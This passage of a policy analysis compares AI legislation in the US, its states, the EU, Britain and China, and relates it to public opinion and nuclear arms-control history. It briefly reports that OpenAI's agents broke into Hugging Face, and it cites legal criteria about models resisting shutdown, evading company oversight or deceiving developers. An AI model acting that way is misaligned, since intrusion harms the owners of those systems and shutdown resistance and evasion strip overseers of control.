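The emergency power is limited. It would cover only catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The intrusion into Hugging Face might not have qualified. The first order could last up to 45 days. Later orders could last up to 90 days each, and each would require a new finding. A member of the president's cabinet would hold the power, so it would be of little use under a president who thinks the danger is a hoax.

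Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by issuing an emergency order. Had it been law in June, it might have stopped the administration from using export controls against Anthropic, depending on how officials described the danger. Companies would get hearings and written reasons, which Anthropic did not get, but the government would be less able to improvise.

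Trahan's revision would regulate more of the research itself. According to Lau and colleagues, developers would have to disclose recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its successors largely without people, and submit it to audits. Rules that take effect only when a model is released would not cover this work. Trahan had not published the revised text by November 29, so it is unclear how much human involvement would exempt a project.

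The scope of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act depends on how it defines superintelligence. The criteria include a model's ability to accelerate AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The ban could cover existing models if one of these abilities is enough, but if all are required, developers could build much more capable models before it applied. The bill would constrain frontier research more than any of the other bills, but nothing suggests it could get 60 votes in the Senate.

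The AI Kill Switch Act may have a better chance of passing because it has bipartisan sponsors and voters can easily understand the idea. But officials would need to know when to use the switch, and the bill wouldn't give them regular information about what models are doing inside companies.

The sponsors also disagree about which department should be in charge. The FRONTIER Act would give the job to the Commerce Department, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to the Energy Department, and the AI Kill Switch Act to Homeland Security. Trahan argues that the Commerce Department would work in the open instead of inside "the national security apparatus", although the incident reports under her bill would be confidential. Different committees oversee these departments, so the committee chairs have a stake in the choice.

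### Early December 2026

The Associated Press reported that by December 4, lawmakers had not agreed on which core ideas should go into a law, whether it should preempt state laws or whether the Senate needed a new committee on AI. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. The AI provisions that lawmakers hoped to attach to the year-end defense bill concerned chip exports to China.

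The new Congress will have more people who want to work on the issue. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and investigate AI malfunctions, but a caucus can't send a bill to the floor. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. On December 1, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee. Schumer had not said whether he supported one.

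Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits, thinks federal rules are more likely than they were a year ago because the public is more engaged and states are passing their own laws. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March framework. That may be the easiest way to get a law, but the framework's main requests to Congress are about children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, and Congress could grant them all without getting any information about AI training runs.

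## Do places where people worry more oversee frontier AI more closely?

Places where people worry more about AI do not consistently oversee frontier research more closely. Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI, but Congress has passed no law on frontier research. The European Union has a binding law that covers several countries where people are less worried. China also has binding rules, although Chinese people seem to like AI more than Americans do. Three American states have passed laws that cover some of what happens inside frontier laboratories, mostly by copying one another.

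### Concern in 25 countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 28,333 adults in 24 countries and separate surveys of Americans. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. Concern was highest in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, where about half of adults were more concerned than excited.

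Public concern does not determine how strictly governments regulate frontier AI. The EU's rules for AI models are the same in all nine EU countries in the survey, although a larger share of people were mainly concerned in Italy and Greece than in the other seven. The United States does not have stricter federal rules than the EU, despite greater public concern.

Pew's question is an imperfect measure of concern about catastrophe because it asks about AI in daily life. A French woman who enjoys using a chatbot but fears that a later model could kill millions of people might well say she is equally concerned and excited. The interviews also took place in the first half of 2025, before AI agents had broken into anyone's systems.

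Trust in regulators matches regulation a little better than worry does. According to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), a median of 53% of adults trust the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Perhaps people trust the EU more because it has passed an AI law. But people who like the EU are also more likely to trust it on AI, so some of these answers may have little to do with AI policy.

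### California vetoed one law and passed a milder one

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have required developers to hire outside auditors every year. The Assembly approved it 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

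Large majorities of Californians supported the bill in polls commissioned by groups that backed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, worded its poll question differently and found more opposition than support. The bill also got far more attention than most state legislation. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that more than 125 actors, directors and other entertainers urged Newsom to sign it, and that he complained it had "created its own weather system".

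Newsom vetoed SB 1047 anyway. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and objected that the bill ignored whether a system would be used in high-risk settings. That objection is sensible for a rule on products, since a chatbot that advises surgeons needs more care than one that writes poems. But a frontier model can be stolen or escape before anyone uses it, so the objection is a poor one to a rule on frontier research.

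A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which the same senator, Scott Wiener, had written. In the meantime, AI experts had produced a report at Newsom's request. The governor's office says the law responds to the report's recommendations and fills a gap left by the federal government (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It also emphasizes that California's AI industry will continue to thrive.

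Lawmakers gave similar reasons. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentions hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible catastrophic risks, and cites the experts' report and testimony from hearings. It notes that the major developers already publish safety plans voluntarily, but that not all give consistent and sufficient information. This fits the route in which officials write into law what companies already do. The bill's findings say that more transparency would help public trust, but they don't mention voters demanding a law. That omission is only weak evidence about lawmakers' motives, because politicians rarely give electoral reasons in a statute.

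SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety plan that covers internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, they must also send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. But they don't have to notify the state or get its approval before starting a training run.

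SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model can also count if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so SB 53 might not have required the company to report one of the best-known AI accidents so far, unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

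SB 53 also overrides any rules that cities or counties adopt in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Officials in Berkeley therefore couldn't regulate these risks the way Cambridge regulated recombinant DNA research.

### New York and Illinois built on California's law

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in 2025 and then rewrote it to match California's more closely. The two laws require identical safety plans and use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the rewritten act, also copies some of California's reasoning, repeating its point about voluntary safety plans almost word for word.

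New York is stricter than California in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days. A company needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California it can choose another reasonable schedule itself. A large developer also can't develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs.

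The statement required by that last rule contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the rule only resembles a license. A company in Buffalo can lawfully start training a model that it knows could help people make a biological weapon, as long as its paperwork is in order, though its published safety plan must explain how it assesses and reduces such risks. If the company breaks its plan, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, which is not much for a company with at least $500 million in revenue.

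In July 2026, Illinois went further by becoming the first state to require large developers to hire independent auditors every year, starting in 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Like Newsom, Governor JB Pritzker promised growth as well as safety, presenting the law as making Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth" (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026).

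Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as checks on developers' compliance programs. They should reveal whether a company keeps its promises about internal use, but a company that promises little could presumably pass by keeping those few promises. The audits could still be useful, because a company that expects one has a reason to keep better records of what its models do before release.

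The Illinois bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (anintent, 2026, citing NBC News). Both votes took place in May, before the intrusion into Hugging Face, so the intrusion can't explain them. But they came after Anthropic revealed Mythos in April, and after California and New York had shown that a state could pass such a law without driving the companies away.

California could have caught up in September, when alarm about AI was much greater, but it still didn't require audits. Newsom signed two bills on September 9. One creates a registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, bans unregistered people from selling certain AI audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The other, SB 813, lets the state designate organizations as qualified to assess AI risks. Its final text specifies that no developer has to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit, according to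 GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write safety standards for AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). AI safety groups supported that version and technology trade associations opposed it. On August 24, after the Hugging Face intrusion had become public, lawmakers removed the commission and its standards. The software trade group BSA welcomed these changes but still had significant concerns about the bill. The Senate had passed an earlier version 31 to 7, and it accepted the weaker one 37 to 0.

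Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, cited recent news in support of it. "Just this week we learned" that the most powerful AI systems threaten humanity, he said in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But he had introduced the bill long before that week, and the news did not lead lawmakers to restore the commission. Alarm may have made the bill easier to pass and sign without making it stronger.

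| State measure | Internal use | Training | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Assess the risk before using a model for more than training and tests | Safety plan and shutdown ability needed first | Required every year |
| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | Published plan and regular summaries for the state | No notice or approval needed | Not required |
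| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 2027 | Published plan and regular summaries for the state | Disclosure statement needed first | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315, in force from 2027 | Published plan must cover it | Registration-style disclosures | Required every year from 2028 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in 2026 | No new duty | No new duty | Voluntary, with rules for auditors |

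None of the enacted laws regulates training as directly as SB 1047 would have. The three frontier laws mainly govern what a company writes down, publishes and reports, and two have not yet taken effect.

### The EU already had a bill when ChatGPT arrived

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few voters were thinking about AI. The draft regulated AI according to its use, such as hiring or policing, so a model with many uses didn't fit it well. National governments had already begun to discuss this problem when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT made general-purpose models a central issue in the negotiations, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for their developers.

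That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties with codes of conduct. France and Germany had AI start-ups that they hoped would compete with American companies. Italy's position counts against the idea that concern drives oversight, since Italians were among the most worried in Pew's survey little more than a year later. The negotiators kept binding duties in the final deal, with the strictest ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk.

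As with Mythos, the dates can't show whether voters or officials mattered more. But the existing draft clearly helped, as Kingdon's account would predict. European lawmakers could add a chapter to it, while members of Congress had to start from scratch.

Under the law, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

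Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

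On paper, these powers are stronger than those any American state has over frontier developers, but they mostly depend on a model reaching the European market. The law generally exempts research and testing before that point, so a company that trained a dangerous model in Texas and never offered it to Europeans could avoid most of them.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, until December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies need for compliance weren't ready. Businesses and some governments had also complained that the rules would be expensive and make Europe less competitive. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule, although workers who fear that a computer will reject their job applications probably care more about the postponed rules.

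### Britain has the experts but not the law

British support for AI regulation was strong before ChatGPT was released. Dreksler and colleagues report that it rose from 66% in 2020 to 80% in 2022, while American support rose from 57% to 66%. In September 2023, 60% of British adults said their government was doing too little to regulate AI and only 3% said it was doing too much.

Officials were worried too, and in November 2023 the British government hosted the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety and set up what is now the AI Security Institute to test frontier models. The institute has examined many of the leading models before their release, but developers give it access voluntarily, and it cannot order them to delay or change a model.

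The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. It won a majority large enough to pass a bill without the opposition's help, but it still hasn't introduced one. Ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain and have tried to stay on good terms with the Trump administration, which dislikes foreign rules on American technology companies. Those goals probably explain the delay better than public opinion does.

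The institute may also have made a law seem less urgent, because ministers can point to its tests when asked what they are doing about dangerous AI. NIH's guidelines may have had the same effect for genetic engineering.

### China's binding rules are mostly about services

Pew did not survey China, but other polls suggest that Chinese people are comparatively positive about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The real gap may be smaller, because Ipsos's Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole. Some respondents may also have hesitated to criticize a technology that their government promotes.

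China still adopted binding rules on generative AI in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Companies must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering chatbots that can influence public opinion. The rules also forbid content that threatens the state and require companies to uphold "core socialist values". Officials apparently worried most that chatbots would spread information the Communist Party couldn't control.

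The 2023 rules don't apply to research on models that a company hasn't offered to the public in mainland China. Under these rules, a company in Hangzhou can use an unreleased, unregistered model to design a more capable successor, but it can't release a chatbot that discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre. Officials may still know more about the company's research than the written rules suggest, because they can informally pressure Chinese companies.

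### Is concern sufficient, or even necessary?

| Place | Public opinion | Binding law on frontier developers? | Reach into research | Likely main reason for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | About half mainly concerned | No | Voluntary testing | Opposition from the president and Republican leaders |
| California | Favorable polls on SB 1047, but wording mattered | Yes, after a veto | Summaries of internal-use risk | Expert report and a compromise with industry |
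| New York and Illinois | No clear comparison with other states | Yes, from 2027 | Similar to California, plus audits in Illinois | A law they could copy |
| European Union | About half mainly concerned in Italy and Greece, fewer elsewhere | Yes | Notification and risk assessment, mainly for models meant for sale | A bill already under way |
| United Kingdom | 80% supported regulation in 2022 | No | Voluntary testing | Ministers' wish for investment and good relations with Washington |
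| China | Mostly positive about AI | Yes, for public services | Little under the 2023 rules | The party's control of information |

Public concern is clearly not enough to produce binding oversight. The United States and Britain both have worried publics, yet neither has a national law on frontier research, even though Britain's government had promised one. California's first attempt at a law failed even though the bill was popular in several polls and famous people campaigned for it.

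It is harder to determine whether public concern is necessary for oversight. China imposed strict rules on AI products without a frightened public, but its 2023 rules barely touch research, so they don't show that a government would regulate laboratories without public concern. Every government in the table with a binding law on internal use or risk assessment answers to voters who broadly support AI regulation, but such support is common nearly everywhere. In a worldwide survey in October 2022, 71% of respondents disagreed that AI regulation is "not needed", according to Dreksler and colleagues. Without a democracy where most people oppose AI rules to compare against, nobody can tell whether that support was necessary.

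The location of the industry explains some of the differences. California had the most to lose if companies left, and its governor vetoed the bill that would have regulated training most directly. Illinois, where no leading frontier developer has its headquarters, passed the strongest audit rule. The three state laws cover any developer whose models are available to users in the state, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so a state can regulate developers based elsewhere. Most of the companies affected by the EU's strictest duties are also foreign. But China has a large AI industry and regulated it anyway, so location can't be the whole explanation.

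Legal tradition probably matters as well, since lawmakers in each place used tools they knew. European governments have long required manufacturers to show that toys, machines and medical devices are safe before selling them, so it was natural to ask the same of AI models. China already controlled what websites could publish, and it extended that system to chatbots. The American states relied on published plans, whistleblower protections and fines sought by attorneys general. These traditions may be why EU and Chinese rules address products more than experiments inside companies.

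Party control only partly explains which places regulate frontier AI. Democrats ran all three states that passed frontier laws, and the Utah bill described earlier died after the Trump administration opposed it. But a Republican wrote that bill, and no Republican in the Illinois House voted against SB 315, if anintent's count is right. Britain's Labour Party is on the left and had the votes to pass a law, but didn't pass one. Who controls the executive may matter more than legislators' party, since Newsom and Trump each stopped or weakened measures that others in their own party supported.

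There are too few cases to separate these explanations. Even if concern, industry location, legal tradition and party control were each a yes-or-no factor, they could combine in 16 ways, and the table covers only seven governments. The governments aren't independent of each other either. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) describes New York and Illinois as having replicated California's SB 53, so the three states aren't fully separate evidence. The British, European and American governments also watched each other closely.

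The opinion data are even weaker. Pew asked about daily life, Ipsos about products, and the surveys of British adults about regulation. Without the same poll in all 50 states, we can't tell whether people in Illinois were more worried than people in Ohio when Illinois passed its law. The results could also change quickly, because New York's office won't start receiving reports until 2027 and the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August. A government with strict rules might never inspect anything, and Britain's institute, which has no power to compel anyone, could already know more about frontier models than most regulators.

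## How far can public opinion shape foreign-policy decisions about AI?

Voters have some influence over foreign policy, but leaders can probably ignore them more easily there than on schools or health care. This affects AI oversight at home, because opponents of AI rules often warn that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow down. A legislator who takes this warning seriously has to consider what her voters want and what inspecting American laboratories would cost, and also guess what Chinese laboratories are doing. Much of what the US government knows about those laboratories is secret.

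Most Americans put caution ahead of speed even when a pollster mentions China. But they are evenly divided on whether to work with other countries on AI, so a president can pursue AI diplomacy or neglect it without defying a clear majority.

### Why leaders have more freedom abroad

Suppose intelligence officials tell the president that China's best laboratory is a year behind America's, and he announces that it is three months behind. Voters have no way to check. A few members of Congress might know better from classified briefings, but they can't easily say so in public.

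Presidents also need less approval from Congress for foreign policy than for domestic policy. They can open talks with a rival or restrict exports without a new law, as Trump did with Anthropic's models in June. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but presidents can make many other international agreements without that vote.

Voters may tolerate this partly because they know less about foreign affairs. *A Disconnect Between Foreign Policymakers and the Public?*, Page and Jacobs's draft chapter for a book by Benjamin Page and Marshall Bouton, suggests that Americans hold weaker and less certain views on foreign policy than on health care or jobs, so they are more willing to defer to the executive.

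People also take cues from leaders they trust. In his book *In Time of War*, the political scientist Adam Berinsky argued that Americans' support for wars since the 1940s depended heavily on what their own party's leaders said. If the same is true of AI, Republicans who agree with Trump about China in a poll may be following his position more than shaping it.

### How often do officials and the public disagree?

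In eight pairs of surveys between 1974 and 2002, the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations put many of the same questions to the public and to officials in Congress and the administration. Page and Jacobs compared the answers to 1,153 of these questions.

| Type of foreign policy | Questions with a gap of at least 10 points | Questions with majorities on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 81% | 33% |
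| Defense | 70% | 28% |
| Diplomatic | 70% | 22% |
| All | 73% | 26% |

Each survey included only about 78 officials, and even in a random sample that small, chance alone could easily produce a 10-point gap. But more than half of the gaps were at least 20 points, so the two groups were that far apart on about 42% of all questions. The gaps were most common on economic questions such as tariffs, where Page and Jacobs think business has the most influence. Decisions about selling AI chips abroad probably belong in that category.

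These figures show a large gap, but not that it is larger than the gap on domestic policy. The surveys measured what officials preferred, and officials and the public were on the same side of most foreign-policy questions. The studies of American states instead measured which policies governments adopted, and those policies matched majority opinion only about half the time.

The gaps between officials and the public also lasted. On six prominent issues where the gap was very large at some point, including protecting American jobs and strengthening the United Nations, it was wider in 2002 than in 1974. Officials had neither adopted the public's view nor persuaded the public of their own, which counts against the idea that people simply follow their leaders. Perhaps people follow party leaders on unfamiliar questions, including most questions about AI, but trust their own experience on jobs.

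Elections didn't make much difference either. Officials disagreed with the public on 73% of questions when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and on 71% when control was divided. Only two of the eight surveys took place under unified government, so the evidence is weak, but it gives little reason to expect the new Democratic majorities to close the gap on their own.

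### Whose views do officials follow?

Jacobs and Page (2005) used the same surveys in *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* to test whether officials' preferences were closest to those of business leaders, experts, labor leaders or the general public. They compared all four groups at once because two groups often want the same thing. Business leaders with international interests had the strongest and most consistent influence, followed by experts and then labor leaders. The general public had considerably less influence than labor leaders, except under particular conditions.

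Jacobs and Page's study has the same weakness as Gilens and Page's work on affluent citizens. Business leaders, experts and officials often attended the same universities and read the same newspapers, so they could reach the same conclusions without influencing each other. But if Jacobs and Page are roughly right, the warnings that AI executives and scientists gave in September 2026 were more likely to change American foreign policy than a ten-point rise in public concern.

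Some writers have approved of officials ignoring the public. In the 1950s, the journalist Walter Lippmann called public opinion "a dangerous master of decisions when the stakes are life and death". The political scientist Ole Holsti reviewed the evidence in 1992 and found that this view had not held up well. Americans knew few details about foreign affairs, but their collective opinions were fairly stable and usually shifted only in response to events. The Chicago surveys fit this description. For example, the public consistently favored humanitarian aid and opposed military aid.

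If Holsti is right that public opinion is stable and sensible, officials have one less reason to ignore it, but they may still do so. An experiment provides better evidence of influence. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) asked members of Israel's parliament to consider a hypothetical crisis and randomly varied what they were told about public opinion. The politicians were more willing to use force when told that the public favored it, and they thought defying the public would be politically damaging.

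Tomz and colleagues also asked citizens in Israel and the United States to choose between hypothetical candidates or parties with randomly assigned characteristics. Security policy mattered about as much to them as economic and religious policy, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. So voters could influence foreign policy by electing different people, even if no politician changed position.

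These results are less contradictory than they seem. War is one of the most salient issues, and politicians in the experiment were told plainly what the public wanted. Most of the Chicago questions were on less dramatic subjects, and officials may never have seen a poll on many of them. On AI, a clear majority of Americans currently favors caution, but there is no clear majority for or against coordination with other countries. American officials have little evidence that they would lose their jobs over either issue.

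### Fear of fallout and the 1963 test ban

In March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was far more powerful than its designers had expected. Fallout landed on people in the Marshall Islands and on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died later that year. Scientists then found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's teeth. Parents who had no opinion on nuclear strategy objected strongly to the contamination of their children's milk, and a movement to stop nuclear testing grew in several countries.

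The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

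Historians disagree about why the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons, gives protesters and world opinion much of the credit. Marc Trachtenberg sees the treaty mainly as part of a wider settlement between Washington and Moscow, in which keeping nuclear weapons out of West German hands was a central concern. Others emphasize President Kennedy's leadership, the shock of the Cuban missile crisis, and his hope of stopping China from getting the bomb.

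The timing suggests that public fear was not the whole explanation, because people had worried about fallout for years without getting a treaty, and Kennedy resumed atmospheric tests in 1962 despite the protests. But the treaty's terms match what the public feared, since it banned the tests that spread the most fallout. It allowed underground tests, so the arms race continued out of public view, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. Public alarm probably made some kind of ban more attractive and influenced what it covered, but the timing depended on diplomacy.

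Monitoring also limited what the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty covered. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but the Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet territory to check suspected underground tests. The Americans asked for seven inspections a year, the Soviets offered at most three, and they never agreed, so the treaty didn't ban underground tests. AI training runs, like underground tests, are hard to monitor from a distance, so an AI treaty that covered only what outsiders can see would leave out most frontier research.

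### A million marchers and no freeze

In 1980, the defense analyst Randall Forsberg published a four-page proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* (2026), which argues for applying the idea to AI, describes how quickly it spread. In 1980, 59% of voters in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts backed a freeze, including in places that voted for Ronald Reagan. Later ballot measures passed almost everywhere they appeared, and together covered about a third of the American electorate. In June 1982, around a million people marched in New York.

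The nuclear freeze movement never achieved a freeze. The House passed a nonbinding resolution by 278 votes to 149 in 1983, but the Senate rejected a similar one. Reagan opposed a freeze, arguing that it would lock in Soviet advantages, and in 1984 he won 49 states against a Democrat who supported it. Evidently, many people who had voted for a freeze in ballot measures also voted for Reagan.

Yet in 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles, which went further than a freeze would have for those weapons. Wittner credits the protesters with much of this, and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that they pushed Reagan into arms talks earlier than he wanted. Paul Lettow emphasizes Reagan's own long-standing wish to abolish nuclear weapons. Other historians give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who came to power in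 1985, or to the American military buildup that the protesters opposed.

Reagan began to sound more conciliatory in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took office, so Gorbachev can't fully explain the change. An election was approaching, which fits Wittner's account. But a dangerous war scare had also occurred a few months earlier, and the political scientist Beth Fischer thinks it helped change Reagan's mind.

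Public pressure probably did more to get the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate than to get them to agree. Talks on long-range missiles opened in the same month as the New York march, but Reagan's first proposals would have required the Soviets to give up much of what they valued most. A president under pressure can satisfy many voters by starting negotiations, because negotiations are visible, and voters may not learn for years whether he meant to reach a deal.

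Irreplaceable, the group running the new campaign to halt frontier AI development, has copied the freeze movement's simple demand and broad coalition. Its first national walkout was planned for October 20, 2026, with partners including a nurses' union, climate groups and the Women's March, according to its *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. In *Our Plan*, the group says it will start from anger about data centers, electric bills, layoffs and children, make AI an issue no politician can avoid in 2028, and have binding federal rules in place by January 1, 2030.

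However, the timetable leaves out the part of Forsberg's proposal that answered the main objection to it. The freeze would apply to both sides, so a supporter could tell a worried neighbor that the Soviets would have to stop too. Irreplaceable's plan has steps for a coalition, an election and a federal law, but none for an agreement with China. That step could be added fairly easily, although reaching an agreement would be difficult.

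Conservative critics object to treating the nuclear freeze movement as a model for campaigns about AI risk. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Politicians who shared this view in the 1980s felt free to ignore a very large protest.

### How "China will overtake us" changes the question

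Suppose a senator is considering a bill that would require safety tests during each large training run, delaying every new American model by two months. As a domestic question, the issue is whether a lower risk of disaster justifies the delay, and her voters can have a useful opinion about that.

An opponent then tells the senator that Chinese companies are only four months behind. If American developers release one major model a year and each takes two months longer than before, they will lose their lead after two models unless China slows down too. She needs to know whether the four-month estimate is accurate, whether Beijing would impose similar tests, and what a Chinese lead would mean for American security. She will get most of her answers from the executive branch, which may oppose the bill, and from the companies that would have to obey it.

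This argument is a reasonable objection to a long halt by the United States alone, because a rival might catch up, but it is a poor objection to most monitoring. A duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours barely delays a model, and an inspector who discovers that thieves could copy the model protects America's lead. Politicians who use the same argument against every level of oversight either are not thinking carefully or have other reasons for opposing it.

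President Trump resisted calls for an AI slowdown because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Associated Press reports that he also sees the industry as driving the stock market, so China may not be his only reason.

### Do voters accept the argument?

Most voters seem to prefer developing AI carefully to racing China when a pollster makes them choose. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten preferred a careful approach to AI that manages potential risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In September 2026, about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was a highly important goal for government AI policy, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

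But the Fox question asked voters about "a careful approach," which sounds sensible, without mentioning that it might let China take the lead. When CBS asked about China separately, most Americans said the United States must develop AI faster than China does. Many people evidently want American companies to be careful and stay ahead. Companies can do both if their lead is large or the precautions don't slow them much, but people haven't told pollsters which they would give up if companies can't.

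One way to be careful without falling behind is to persuade other countries to be careful too, but the public is divided on this approach. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently, a difference within the three-point margin of error. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans opposed it. Voters aged 65 and over favored it by nine points, and those under 30 were evenly split.

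The two polls suggest that many people want both careful AI development and independent action by the United States. If the same voters had answered both questions, at least 29% would have wanted both, since 80% and 49% add up to 129%. The polls were five months apart, so the exact figure means little. But these voters would be especially likely to be swayed by the warning about China, because they want the United States to be cautious and don't want it to ask other countries to do the same.

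Despite this split, Americans might still support a deal with China. "Other countries" could mean Britain and Japan, and a voter might reject foreign influence on American rules but welcome an agreement that restrained China. In 2002, the public supported some international agreements much more than officials did. For example, 75% of the public but only 49% of officials supported the Kyoto agreement on global warming. Support might be far higher than 51% if a question described a specific AI treaty with inspections on both sides.

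### Chips for China

Congress has found it easier to act on AI as a foreign threat. In early December 2026, House and Senate leaders approved including three bills in the final version of the annual defense bill, all of which would restrict China's access to AI chips. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include them on December 3, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The defense bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

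The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad, and the Match Act would restrict the equipment that China needs to make its own. A similar measure failed a year earlier, when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied with White House support to have it removed from the 2025 defense bill.

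Most of the fighting over these bills was among officials and companies. In January 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, clashed publicly with Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, over an early version of the AI Overwatch Act. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that Sacks endorsed a post accusing the bill of limiting the president's authority, while Mast accused a critic of repeating Nvidia's talking points. Both sides claimed to be tougher on China, so they were disputing who should decide.

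In late October, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang acknowledged an affair, and Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded. Licensing records published in November showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by May, according to Lau and colleagues. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes sponsors from both parties citing the scandal as a reason to pass bills they had already written.

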